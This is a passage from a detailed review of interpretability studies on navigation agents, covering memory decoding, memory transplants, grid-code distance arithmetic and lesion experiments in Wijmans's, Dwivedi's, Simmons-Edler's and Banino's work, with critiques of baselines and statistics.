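In the second experiment on the agents' memories, Wijmans and colleagues tested whether a map of the building could be decoded from them. They trained a separate network to turn the 3,072 numbers in an agent's memory into an occupancy map of 96 × 96 squares, each marked free or blocked. The map is allocentric, so it does not turn with the agent. The decoder had to predict only the area within 2.5 m of the agent's path. They tested it on the final memories from 5,000 journeys, in buildings that neither the agent nor the decoder had encountered in training.

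They scored each predicted map by intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the total area that either covers. Suppose a decoder marks 100 squares, the true region also has 100, and 50 squares are in both. Together the two regions cover 150 squares, so the score is 50/150, or 33%.

The average score was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for the untrained network's. If the predicted and true regions were the same size, these scores would mean that they shared about half their area for the trained agent and a little over a fifth for the untrained network. Wijmans's dissertation describes the result as "a detailed occupancy grid", which is generous given the average score. Some individual maps are much better than the average, but the paper also shows a very poor one.

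The decoder often drew walls correctly in places the agent had not reached. For instance, when the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel wall on the other side to form a corridor, even though the agent may never have touched the second wall. The decoder's training data included many corridors, so it could predict one based on that training. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for these predictions.

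It is hard to tell from these scores how much of the layout is in the memory. Any floor the agent has walked on must be free, so a good record of the path is already part of an occupancy map, and a decoder that has learned typical house layouts could fill in much of the rest. The untrained network does not settle this, because a network with random weights may record both the path and the walls poorly. A better comparison would be a decoder given only the agent's true path. If it also scored 32.5%, a record of the path in memory would be enough to explain the result. If it scored much lower, the memory must contain something more, such as where the agent had bumped into things.

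The same decoding gave mixed results for agents with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a network builds a map only when the task has no easier solution, and that blindness removes the easier solutions.

### Forgotten detours

If the memory were a complete recording of the journey, a decoder should recover every part of it about equally well. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict where the agent had been *k* steps earlier, for *k* up to 256. They measured the error relative to how far the agent had moved since then:

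error = ‖predicted position − true position‖ / ‖true position − current position‖

For positions 100 steps back, the relative error was 0.55 and the absolute error was about 1 m. Decoders given a memory from a different journey had a relative error of 1.0 and an absolute error of 3.2 m.

The errors were larger for positions on a detour than for the rest of the path. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent's memory depends on the task, so it keeps the useful route to the goal and forgets detours such as visits to dead ends. This fits the transplant results, in which the second agent skipped many of the detours.

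The larger errors could also come from the way the decoder estimates positions. Every journey starts at the origin of the coordinates, and the agent receives its current position at each step, so a decoder could estimate many earlier positions by assuming that the agent had come fairly directly from the start. Those estimates would be accurate on direct stretches and inaccurate on loops, even if the memory held equally little about both. The comparison with memories from other journeys does not rule this out, because those memories contain the wrong current position. The transplant is better evidence that something about the detours has been lost or marked as useless, though an agent that remembered a dead end perfectly would also avoid it.

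### Training a memory for a blind agent to use

Later work has mostly extended these experiments rather than repeated them, and the exact figures still appear to come from five pairs of agents from one research group. In the closest follow-up, *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) used the transplant as a training method, training a sighted agent to build a memory that a blind helper could use to navigate.

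The sighted agent travels through a building and updates its memory from camera images. At regular points, the researchers copy this memory to a group of blind helpers, each with a different nearby goal. Each helper keeps the copy unchanged during its short journey and has a small recurrent memory of its own. Training compares the helper's actions with those on the shortest path. Unlike in the transplant, the error signal goes back through the helper into the sighted agent's network, which learns to store what the helper needs. The team leaves out goals that a helper could reach by walking almost straight ahead, since these would teach the network little about obstacles.

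Bono and colleagues explain why the helper has to be blind by describing an agent that walks round a square obstacle and later risks bumping into it. A sighted agent can avoid the obstacle by looking at it again or by remembering where it is. They expect training to favour looking, partly because memory is limited and the network tends to discard anything it can see again. Learning to remember is also harder, because the training signal weakens as it travels back through many time steps. A blind helper can't look, so training can correct its errors only by improving its memory.

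This supports the suspicion of Wijmans and colleagues that vision makes a map less necessary, and gives a more specific reason for it. If a network stores the layout mainly when it can't see, the 2023 findings from blind agents are a poor guide to what a robot with a camera would remember. In *Learning with a Mole*, the researchers trained the memory directly for use by another agent, so it isn't an example of a map emerging unprompted. The method significantly improved navigation in tests on a real robot in an office building.

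Bono and colleagues also examined the contents of this memory and concluded that training had made it good for navigation but not for reconstructing the scene. A decoded floor plan may therefore be a poor measure of a navigation memory, because an agent needs to know where it can walk and can do so without storing enough for a decoder to draw an accurate picture.

### How much of a map it is

Wijmans and colleagues put "Maps" in the title of their paper, which won one of four outstanding paper awards at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Wijmans described the experiment in a Georgia Tech news item as training an agent on a task in a complex environment, "and the result was mapping". The paper is more careful, stating in its appendix that the findings do not cover all the properties O'Keefe and Nadel required of a map.

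One of those properties is the ability to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where that place is. An animal with a map can look around, work out where it is on the map, and plan from there. The blind agents never have to do this because they receive their position at every step. Even the second agent that lost its position readings started from one end of the first agent's journey, and it had learned in training which end to expect. No experiment tested whether it could work out its location from an unknown starting point in the building.

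O'Keefe and Nadel also tied the cognitive map to a mechanism in the hippocampus. Apart from identifying a few units that register collisions, Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about how the LSTM stores spatial information or whether it contains grid-like units. A decoded floor plan is equally compatible with an internal grid, a list of remembered positions, or some other code.

They also list other limits. The agents moved on flat floors in houses, which have very regular layouts, so the results may not carry over to a drone in a forest. The agents' movements were free of noise, while animals and robots must cope with errors in every step. Each agent lost its memory at the end of a journey, whereas an animal may spend years in the same surroundings.

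The paper's looser definition of a map, a representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, is still useful, and the blind agents' memory partly meets it. A second agent given the first agent's memory travels more efficiently in either direction, without repeating the first one's detours. There is weaker evidence that the memory includes the positions of walls and open floor beyond the first agent's own path. The evidence is weakest that the first agent used such a layout to choose its actions, because only the second agent, which had its own weights, took the shortcuts.

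*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) later applied the term "cognitive maps", citing Tolman, to layouts decoded from a language model. Decoders used the model's internal activity to predict what was in each square of a simple grid world. A small neural network identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear decoder identified only 39.1%. The paper suggests that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly, but the more flexible decoder may also have worked out some of the layout itself. The same concern applies to the blind agents' floor plans, because Wijmans and colleagues used a linear decoder for collisions but a much more powerful one for the map. The language model's maps also became less accurate after it had reasoned about its next move, so a decoder's success can depend on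 when researchers read the activity.

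## Decoding position and layout from agents that can see

Most robots and simulated navigation agents have a camera, so it matters whether the findings from blind agents apply to them. Wijmans and colleagues examined this in an appendix to their 2023 paper, using an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible surface. They could not repeat the memory transplant because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path on this task, leaving a second agent almost nothing to improve. They did repeat the floor-plan decoding, again with an untrained network for comparison.

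### Two measures of map accuracy

The result depended on how they scored the maps. They report that the untrained network's memory did better on intersection over union, the overlap measure they had used for the blind agents. But the paper lists the two scores, 40.1% and 42.9%, in an order that would give the trained agent the higher one. If the wording is right, the untrained network scored 42.9%. The trained agent's memory did better on class-balanced accuracy, with 61.8% against 53.1%.

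Class-balanced accuracy gives free and blocked squares equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of free squares marked free + share of blocked squares marked blocked)

Suppose 40 of an area's 100 squares are free and 60 are blocked. One decoder marks every square as free. Another marks only 24 as free, 18 of them correctly.

| | Decoder that marks all 100 squares free | Decoder that marks 24 squares free |
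|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true free area | 40/100 = 40% | 18/46 = 39% |
| Free squares it gets right | 40 of 40 (100%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Blocked squares it gets right | 0 of 60 (0%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 67.5% |

The map with no walls scores highest on overlap because that measure ignores correctly marked blocked squares. The untrained network's balanced accuracy of 53.1% is only about three points above the blank map's, so its overlap score may come mostly from marking many squares as free. The trained agent's 61.8% is better evidence that its memory holds some information about walls, though not very much. Wijmans and colleagues also weighted errors on blocked squares three times as heavily as errors on free ones, which affects how many squares the decoder marks as free.

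For the blind agents, training had raised the overlap score by 20 points. With a depth camera, an untrained network scored about as well as a trained one. The likely reason is that depth images show the nearby walls directly, and even a recurrent network with random weights keeps traces of its recent inputs. A floor plan decoded from a sighted agent therefore shows little about learning unless it clearly beats the plan from an untrained network. (The absolute scores of blind and sighted agents are not comparable, since the researchers tested them in different sets of buildings.)

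Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment is inconclusive, but that any map in the sighted agent's memory must be much harder to decode. They suspect that sight offers the network an easier solution. They also suggest that a sighted agent might store a sparser map, such as a graph of which places connect to which, and that the camera could fill in the details. Such an agent might remember that the hall leads to the kitchen but not where the hall's walls are, so a decoder that has to fill in 96 × 96 squares from its memory would score badly. They did not test this idea.

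### What two kinds of camera agent remember

An earlier study, *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022), tried to decode a wider range of information from sighted agents. The researchers trained the agents by reward in simulated rooms. Some agents had to find a named object, such as a bowl. Others had to reach a given point and received its distance and direction at every step. All had a colour camera and a memory of 512 gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

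Well-trained agents seldom bump into things or retrace their steps, so recordings of them contain few examples of either. Dwivedi and colleagues instead had a person steer through the rooms, exploring thoroughly and colliding on purpose, and ran every network along the same paths. They then trained decoders on the networks' activity and tested the decoders in other rooms. Each decoder combined many small decision trees, so it could pick up nonlinear relationships. Among other things, the decoders predicted whether the agent could stand at various spots around it, whether the target was in view, whether the agent had been in its current location before, and how far it was from its starting point.

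The better of the two object-seeking agents found its target 45.8% of the time. Decoders could predict from its memory whether a spot just ahead was reachable (the predictions correlated with the truth at 0.45), but they did worse for directions closer to the agent's back. They also predicted whether the target was visible, as well as past visits, better than they could from untrained networks. Elapsed time would help predict past visits, since revisits become more common late in a run, but it can't easily explain an advantage over untrained networks on the same paths.

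The agent's distance from its starting point was only slightly easier to decode than from an untrained network, and its direction from the start was about equally hard. Collisions were also hard to decode, although a linear decoder had detected them almost perfectly in the blind agents. The object-seeking agent's memory therefore mostly encoded what lay in front of it and whether it had been there before. This information is useful for avoiding obstacles and repeated searches, but it is much less than an allocentric map of the room.

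The point-seeking agents were much more successful, with one reaching its target 92.5% of the time at an SPL of 75.5%. Decoders could predict which spots were reachable in every direction, including behind the agent, where the camera could not see. This looks like memory of the layout, but the same decoding worked on untrained networks. To find the cause, Dwivedi and colleagues disabled one input at a time:

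- With noise in place of the target's distance and direction, only the camera remained informative. Reachable spots in view were then easier to decode than those out of view.
- With blank images, the spots behind the agent became the easier ones. If the distance to the target has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the place it moved from is free.

The apparent map of the area all around the agent combined a view of the floor ahead with information about the agent's most recent step. Navigation training did not improve the visual part of this map in the agent whose vision network had already learned to classify photographs.

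The agent's distance from its starting point could be decoded only from trained agents that received the target reading. Even these agents may not have stored that distance. The units most useful to the decoder hardly changed during a run, while some others tracked the distance to the target, and Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the decoder combined the two. Past visits and collisions could not be decoded from the trained point-seeking agents, and with blank images they were slightly easier to decode from untrained agents. An agent that always receives the direction to its target has little use for either, so training may have made its memory keep less information about them.

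Dwivedi and colleagues then silenced chosen units by fixing each one at its average activity. In the object-seeking agent, silencing just ten units that carried information about the target reduced SPL far more than silencing 50 random units. Silencing the units most informative about reachable spots reduced SPL less and raised the success rate. In a point-seeking agent, silencing 50 such reachability units had almost no effect, so the agent relied little on the units that carried most of the decodable information about free floor.

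Silencing 50 units linked to distance from the start, however, brought the point-seeking agent's performance close to zero. Six of these units were also among the most informative about the distance to the target, and silencing only those six caused a drastic drop, so the result may not mean that the agent relied on a record of its journey. The agent also depended on information beyond what the researchers had decoded. When they silenced half of the units that were irrelevant to the decoded information, its SPL fell from 71.4% to 31.4%.

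### Remembering a world larger than the view

These agents worked in single rooms, where a camera shows much of what an agent needs. An agent that sees only a small part of a large world has more reason to remember the rest. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, an arena of 96 × 96 squares with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, and it has to eat, drink and sleep while avoiding predators. Lakes never run dry, but the agent can use up the cows in one area, so it has to leave and come back later.

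The agent earns reward by keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half of their maximum. It gets 0.5 per step when all four are high enough and 0.3 when one is too low. It gets no reward for exploring or reaching a particular place. The agent is model-free, meaning it learns which actions lead to reward without learning a separate model to predict their consequences. Its memory consists of 512 gated recurrent units.

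Trained agents began an episode by walking in widening loops around their starting point. Later they returned to food patches by direct routes. Agents without a recurrent memory often got stuck in small loops and survived for a much shorter time.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions. They trained each decoder on the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the last quarter. The decoders predicted position relative to the starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. They did no better than chance at predicting position relative to the agent's own body. One decoder worked across many arenas for the same agent, so it did not rely on a particular layout.

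The predictions of future positions are weaker evidence of a plan than they appear. Simmons-Edler and colleagues derived the chance level from how far the agent moves on average. But an agent near the edge of the arena can move almost only inwards, and these agents often returned to their starting point in the middle. A decoder that knew only the current position could use both facts to estimate past and future positions somewhat better than chance. A fairer baseline would be a decoder given only the agent's true current position.

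The blind agents' future positions were harder to predict than the foraging agents'. Wijmans and colleagues could predict a blind agent's position ten steps ahead better from its own memory than from a memory of a different journey, but they could not do this for positions much further ahead. Their decoders made large errors when an agent had to turn back, which the agent could not have foreseen in an unfamiliar building. The foraging agents had already explored much of their arena by the last quarter of an episode, so their later movements may have been more regular and therefore easier to predict.

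A more important difference is that Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave their main agents an extra output trained to report the agent's position relative to the start. When they removed this training target, decoding fell to chance. The position code therefore came from supervision, as in the networks that developed grid-like units, and reward alone did not produce one that could be decoded linearly. At least for the position code, this conflicts with the paper's claim that the agents' planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics".

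Removing the position target also made the agents perform worse in large arenas, though not in small ones, but their movement patterns changed little. Either much of the foraging behaviour does not need a good position estimate, or the agents trained without the target stored position in a form that a linear decoder misses. Similarly, networks that lost 90% of their connections to pruning performed about as well as full ones, even though position was easier to decode from them.

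Li and Liu (2025) are more optimistic about reward alone. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, they trained a recurrent agent in mazes using only sparse rewards and found a close linear match between its neural activity and the shape of its paths. But a maze's walls largely determine those paths, so activity that follows the agent's movements would match the paths even without a stored layout.

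### Choosing which patch to revisit

The evidence for planning in ForageWorld is mainly behavioural. Simmons-Edler and colleagues collected 7,978 examples in which five agents could have returned to one patch or another. They fitted a regression to predict the choice from each patch's history, measured 50 steps before the agent ate there. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, and these two effects were by far the largest. Agents also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators, and slightly preferred patches where their position estimates had been less accurate.

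This is reasonable evidence that memory influences where the agents go, since a patch 50 steps away would often be out of view. It is less clear that they plan. The regression does not include distance, and the patches an agent visited most recently are often the closest, so the agents could partly be choosing short trips. Together, the variables explain only a modest part of the choices (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.12, where higher values mean better predictions). An agent could also learn through reward to turn back towards places with many cows without comparing routes or their outcomes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mostly call the behaviour "planning-like", which is a better description than planning.

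### A robot's memory of its own movements

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied an agent on a physical robot over 262 journeys in a real building. Two of the team, Bono and Antsfeld, also worked on *Learning with a Mole*. A fast robot cannot stop or turn instantly, so it has to allow for where its current motion will carry it. According to *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation*, an overview from Naver Labs Europe, the laboratory behind the study, the agent had learned realistic dynamics and used them for open-loop forecasting, or predicting its own motion without waiting for new sensor readings.

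Janny and colleagues also report that the agent's memory held elements of the scene's structure, information from its exploration, and fairly precise plans over a limited horizon. The agent's estimate of future reward was related to planning over longer distances.

The robot study comes closest to showing that a sighted agent's memory combines layout and plan, but here too the agent had help. It received localisation as an input, and the researchers trained it to report the goal's position relative to itself, so we would expect its memory to contain information about where the goal lies. The learned dynamics are more interesting, but they concern how the robot's body moves and are not a map of the building.

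The laboratory's overview also compares one of its trained agents with a standard robot system that plans on a two-dimensional map. In a cluttered passage, the trained agent slowed down and got through, while the map-based system hit a high chair because its laser scanner senses only at a single height and missed the upper part of the chair. In such a passage, what a robot can see at the moment may matter more than how good its map is.

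### How far the blind-agent result extends

On this evidence, the blind-agent result extends only partly to agents with sight. The foraging agents' return trips show that agents with cameras can still use memory, but no study here clearly recovers a building's layout from a sighted agent that learned by reward alone. Decoding results for the depth-camera agent were close to those for its untrained control, Dwivedi's agents mostly stored what was nearby or in view, and the foraging agents' position code disappeared without its training target.

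The evidence is too limited to conclude that sighted agents do not build maps. Wijmans and colleagues tested a single depth-camera agent on a task it could nearly solve by sight, and they tried to decode only an exact grid of free and blocked squares. A better test would put a sighted agent in an environment, such as a large maze, where it cannot see far enough to find an efficient route on its first visit, and then transplant its memory into a second agent. The second agent would have room to improve on the first one's route, and the route it took could reveal a sparse map that a floor-plan decoder would miss.

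## Interventions on an agent that navigates with a grid code

Most researchers studying sighted agents read information out of a network's memory without changing it, but in 2018 Banino and colleagues altered the memory of the navigating agent they had built around their position-tracking network. The agent stores the grid code from its goal, which is the joint activity, at the goal, of the layer containing its grid-like units. The researchers replaced this stored code, withheld it or silenced parts of it, and measured how the agent's behaviour changed. They did this to test the theory of vector-based navigation, in which an animal finds the straight line to a goal by comparing its current grid code with the one it remembers from the goal.

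### Reading a distance from several lattices

Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, worked out how such a comparison could be done. In the simplest case, a straight track, a module with a scale of 47 cm repeats its activity every 47 cm, so comparing its activity at two places gives only the remainder after dividing the distance between them by 47. Distances of 36, 83 and 130 cm all leave the same remainder, 36 cm. Modules with other scales give other remainders, and usually only one distance within reach fits them all.

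Take the three scales from Banino's first network, 47, 70 and 106 cm, and put the goal 130 cm ahead of the agent:

130 = 2 × 47 + 36

130 = 1 × 70 + 60

130 = 1 × 106 + 24

The task is to recover the distance of 130 cm from the modules' remainders, which are 36, 60 and 24. The network's arena was 2.2 m wide, so only distances up to 220 cm in either direction matter, with negative numbers for places behind the agent. Within that range, the largest scale allows four distances: −188, −82, 24 and 130 cm. The remainders at the other two scales can then be used to choose among them.

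| Distance allowed by the largest scale | Remainder at 70 cm (goal: 60) | Remainder at 47 cm (goal: 36) |
|---|---|---|
| −188 cm | 22 | 0 |
| −82 cm | 58 | 12 |
| 24 cm | 24 | 24 |
| 130 cm | 60 | 36 |

(For places behind the agent, the remainder still counts forwards: −82 is −2 × 70 + 58.)

The middle scale rules out −188 and 24 but only narrowly rules out −82, whose remainder is 58, compared with 60 for the goal. A small error in that module could send the agent the wrong way. The smallest scale prevents this because −82 gives a remainder of 12 there and the goal gives 36, a difference of about half a cycle, which is the largest possible. Only 130 cm fits all three scales.

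The agent will seldom be at a point where every module's cycle begins, but it only needs the difference between the goal's code and its own. Suppose it is at the 40 cm mark and the goal is at 170 cm. In the smallest module, which has a cycle of 47 cm, the remainders are 40 for the agent and 29 for the goal. Subtracting the agent's remainder from the goal's gives −11, and adding one cycle gives 36, as before.

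Bush and colleagues express each remainder as a phase, a fraction of a full cycle of 2π. If Δ*p*ᵢ is the difference in phase between goal and current position in module *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the module's scale, the distance *d* has to satisfy

Δ*p*ᵢ + 2π*n*ᵢ = 2π*d* / *s*ᵢ for every module *i*

where each *n*ᵢ is a whole number of completed cycles. The modules do not supply these whole numbers, so finding *d* means finding a set of them that makes all the equations agree. On a floor, the same calculation along two different axes of the lattice gives two distances, which together define the straight line to the goal.

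### The range of the code and its errors

If the modules were exact, the three remainders in the example would not repeat together until 174,370 cm, or about 1.7 km. This range can be greatest when the scales have no common factor, but here 70 and 106 are both even, which halves it. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* describes the range as growing exponentially with the number of modules. *From A to Z*, an article on grid cells in navigation, credits the fullest analysis of this capacity to the laboratory of Ila Fiete, later one of the critics who ran the training sweeps.

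Near misses like the one at −82 cm limit the range in practice. *Advantages and detection of phase coding in the absence of rhythmicity* reports simulations in which 200 grid cells in five modules encoded location with a median error below 2 cm, but occasionally produced errors of 50 cm or more on a track about 50 m long. A damaged grid code should therefore sometimes indicate a distant wrong location, as well as become slightly less precise everywhere.

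Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, propose that the brain instead combines modules in a hierarchy, with a range equal to the largest scale. If that scale were 106 cm, the code could not distinguish 24 cm from 130 cm. Their theory predicts that neighbouring scales differ by a ratio of 1.4 to 1.7, so the ratio of about 1.5 in Banino's network does not help decide between the two proposals.

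The arithmetic also works without hexagonal fields. Bush and colleagues point out that cells with band-shaped fields, which repeat along a single direction, could supply the same phases. So even if an agent computes a goal vector from a periodic code, its hexagonal units may not be responsible.

### How the agent stores its goal

Banino and colleagues built the agent from three main parts:

- The position-tracking network has an LSTM and a linear layer, as before, but with 256 linear units instead of 512. It receives the agent's velocity, with noise added in the square arena, and has no information about where an episode starts.
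- The vision module learns to predict the activity of simulated place and head direction cells from the camera image. It passes these predictions to the position-tracking network only about 5% of the time, so that network has to rely on movement in between.
- The policy LSTM, with 256 units, chooses among six actions and estimates future reward. It receives features from its own image network, the latest reward, the previous action, and two grid codes.

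One of those codes is the current activity of the linear layer. The other is the goal code, a copy of that layer's activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. The goal code is all zeros until the agent first reaches the goal.

"Grid code" is a loose name for this activity, since only about 55 of the layer's 256 units counted as grid-like. The layer also contains units that respond to heading or borders.

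The researchers did not use reward to train the position-tracking network or the vision module, and they designed the agent to save a code at the goal and feed it to the policy. The policy therefore only had to learn how to use the two codes.

The agent's first test was in a square arena, 2.5 m wide, modelled on the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims to a hidden platform. The goal was invisible, and both it and a coloured cue inside the arena changed place between episodes. Distant buildings outside the arena stayed the same and indicated direction but not distance. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and was moved to a random location, from which it had to find its way back. It averaged 289 points per 90-second episode, or about 29 arrivals, and typically returned directly to the goal once it had found it.

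### Replacing and withholding the goal code

For the substitution test, Banino and colleagues froze the weights of a trained agent and let it reach the goal six times. They then replaced the stored goal code with the code from a random point the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that point and circled it, though there was no goal there. Rats behave similarly when experimenters remove the platform from a water maze.

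The researchers changed the location that the agent's grid code represented, and the agent went to the new location. This is the study's best evidence that the agent uses its code, because neither a general loss of ability nor a learned route to the old goal can explain the result. The main weakness is that the researchers show example paths but don't give a success rate.

The test also does not show how the policy computes a direction from the two codes. Bush and colleagues describe several possible circuits. In one, cells respond to particular combinations of phase differences. In another, the network simulates movement along an axis until its code matches the goal's, so longer distances take longer to compute. A policy trained by reward could learn either of these or a cruder method.

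A cruder method would be for the policy to memorise which way to go for many pairs of codes. The simulated place fields used as training targets kept the same positions in every episode, so a given location could have much the same code throughout training, even when the floor, walls and goal changed. Over a billion training steps in a small arena, the policy could learn a good deal about particular locations without subtracting any phases.

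The substitution also does not isolate the effect of the grid-like units, because the researchers replaced the whole code. An agent that stored its goal as place-cell activity might go to a substituted location too, but they do not report testing this.

In another test, an agent trained without ever receiving the goal code averaged 123.2 points, close to the 112.1 of a plain reinforcement learning agent with no place or grid input. The current grid code was thus of little use without the stored goal code. But the goal was invisible, so removing any good record of its location should lower the score. The agent could in principle have remembered the location in its policy LSTM, but the low score suggests that it did not learn to do this well.

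### Distance and direction in the policy network

If the policy computes a goal vector, its activity should contain the distance and direction to the goal. Banino and colleagues tested this with linear decoders on 200 episodes. After the agent first found the goal and was moved elsewhere, they skipped eight steps so that it could work out its location, then sampled the next twelve. During those twelve steps, the agent has a goal code but has not had time to learn a route.

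Distance and direction were both easier to decode than in an agent that received place-cell activity instead of a grid code. The correlation between decoded and true values was 0.17 higher for distance and 0.22 higher for direction. In episodes with larger decoding errors, the agent also tended to move less accurately towards the goal just afterwards. The correlation was weak (0.22 for each measure), so decoding error accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

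Distance might also appear in this network because the policy LSTM estimates future reward, and an agent close to the goal will usually reach its next 10 points sooner. The network would need something like distance for that estimate even if distance played no part in choosing actions. This explanation works less well for direction, since expected reward in an open arena depends little on whether the goal is north or south.

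### Comparisons with place cells

In theory, grid cells are clearly better than place cells for long-range navigation. Bush and colleagues note that an animal could head for a goal by moving so that its place-cell activity becomes more like the activity at the goal, but this fails over distances longer than the largest place field, because locations that far apart have no active cells in common. The animal could learn which direction goes with which pair of place codes, but would have to relearn this in each new environment.

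Banino and colleagues gave their place-cell agent the true activity of the simulated cells, so it did not have to estimate its position. They tried fields with standard deviations of 7.5, 25 and 75 cm. The agent with 7.5 cm fields did best, scoring 238 in the square arena, compared with 289 for the grid-code agent. Place-cell agents whose fields matched the size of the grid-like units' fields did worse, at 212 and 225.

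The place-cell agent succeeded with narrow fields, which suggests that it was not following similarity, because wide fields should have been better for that. It may have learned the directions between pairs of codes. This was possible because the place fields were fixed, so the agent could reuse what it had learned in every episode. The open arena therefore removed much of the disadvantage that theory predicts for place cells, and the gap between the agents was modest.

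The gap was larger in multi-room mazes. Each episode had a new layout within a square area about 2.7 m on each side, and the goal was now a visible object. In one version, doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal, so the best route kept changing.

| Average score | Rooms | Rooms with changing doors |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-code agent | 346.5 | 284.3 |
| Place-cell agent | 258.8 | 90.5 |
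| Plain reinforcement learning | 137.0 | 48.7 |
| Human expert | 261 | 240.5 |

The plain agent had no place or grid input, so we can learn from its low scores how useful a position signal is, but little about how the signal's form matters. The place-cell agent is a better comparison. Its score fell by almost two thirds when the doors began to change, while the grid-code agent's fell by less than a fifth. The researchers advise against reading much into the comparison with the human, who had only ten practice episodes in each maze.

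The researchers also tested the agents, without retraining, in a longer maze of 2.7 by 4.25 m. The grid-code agent scored 366.5, the plain agent, which had no position signal, scored 219.4, and the place-cell agent scored 175.7. These episodes lasted 210 seconds, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table. The result makes it less likely that the grid-code agent simply memorised pairs of codes, because it had to navigate locations outside its training area. The place-cell agent did worse than the plain agent, so its place codes were evidently of little help outside the training area, and it is a weak comparison for the grid-code agent in this test.

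A further control used the same position-tracking network as the grid-code agent but passed on the network's predicted place-cell and head direction activity instead of the activity of its linear layer. This agent did substantially worse, so the form of the code matters even when both forms come from the same network. But the linear layer's hexagonal patterns may not explain the difference, because that layer also spreads information about each location over many units, while the predictions may concentrate it in a few.

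Banino and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that used a code spread over many units but without lattices, which would distinguish between these explanations. They could have produced such a code, since their network developed no regular lattices when they trained it without dropout. They also did not compare their agent with one that used plain coordinates. These would be simpler still, because a policy can find a goal vector by subtracting one pair of numbers from another, as the blind agents could.

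### Shortcuts through newly opened doors

Banino and colleagues tested in two more mazes whether the agents would take shortcuts. One was a straightened version of Tolman's sunburst maze. The agent started on one side of five parallel corridors, with the goal on the other. At first only the door to the last corridor was open. After the agent reached the goal once, all five doors opened and it returned to the start.

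The grid-code agent, which had trained in the rooms with changing doors, mostly chose the doorways that led directly towards the goal. It averaged 124.1 points, against 60.9 for the place-cell agent and 59.7 for the plain one. The shortcut in this maze was new to the agent, but its training had rewarded it for noticing when a door on the way to the goal was open.

The other maze, the double E-maze, is a stricter test of whether an agent can cross space it has never seen. It had a central room with three corridors on each side and a goal at the bottom left or bottom right. Throughout training, the corridors that offered the shortest routes stayed closed at both ends, so the agent couldn't enter them or see inside. In the test, every corridor opened once the agent had found the goal. The grid-code agent used the new corridors, while the place-cell agent kept to the longer routes it had learned.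 The two had performed about equally well in training, so general skill in this maze does not explain the difference.

An agent can find the correct corridor in Tolman's sunburst maze without a map of the walls. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* (Edvardsen, Bicanski and Burgess, 2019) describes a hand-built simulated navigator that decoded a goal vector from grid cells and turned away from nearby walls. In the maze, it followed the goal vector, turned back when that led into a corridor wall, wandered at random for a while and tried again. It ended up in the correct corridor in most of 64 trials, without using its record of places and the connections between them.

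A goal vector alone does not always get the same navigator home. In one environment, it found its way home past obstacles from all 64 starting points. But when Edvardsen and colleagues moved its home a short distance into a cave-like structure, most trials failed because the vector kept leading it back to the same stretch of wall. It succeeded again once it could choose intermediate goals from places it had already visited.

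Rooms with doors present similar traps, so Banino's agent probably combined the goal vector with something else, such as camera input or route information stored in its policy LSTM. The researchers also describe its behaviour as combining vector-based navigation with getting round barriers. The shortcuts fit their theory well, but that evidence comes from comparing agents. They report the substitution and the lesions only for the open arena, so it is less certain that the stored code steers the agent through a maze in the same way.

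### Silencing the most grid-like units

The lesion experiment tests whether the grid-like units matter more than the other units in the layer. To prepare an agent for it, Banino and colleagues set a random 20% of the units in the goal code to zero during training, choosing a new set every 100 training steps. They expected that an agent trained without this would fail completely when they damaged the code.

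They took the agent that performed best and silenced 25% of the units in its goal code, or 64 of 256, leaving the current grid code intact. They compared three ways of choosing the units, with 100 episodes of each:

| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 64 with the highest gridness | 126.1 |
| 64 at random, sparing units tuned to heading | 152.5 |
| 64 with several irregular fields, none grid-like | 151.7 |

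The last condition is a control. The researchers silenced units picked at random from 174 that had between 3 and 13 fields but fell below the gridness threshold. This did about 26 points less harm than silencing the grid-like units, which suggests that patchy spatial activity alone does not make a unit as useful as a grid-like one.

The decoding results were consistent with the scores. The correlation between decoded and true distance to the goal was 0.45 after the random lesion and 0.38 after the lesion of grid-like units.

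These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. The effect size was 0.38 in both comparisons, meaning the gap between the average scores was 0.38 times the typical spread of scores across episodes. That spread was nearly 70 points, or about seven arrivals at the goal, while the gap was fewer than three arrivals. If the scores follow a bell curve, an episode with the random lesion would score higher than one with the grid-like lesion only about 61% of the time.

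The size of the effect is also less certain than the study suggests. The study reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42, but its own formula, applied to 100 episodes per condition, gives roughly 0.10 to 0.66. The effect is probably not zero in this agent, but all the episodes came from this single trained agent, so the interval does not cover how much the result might vary between agents.

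### Does training with missing units explain the small effect?

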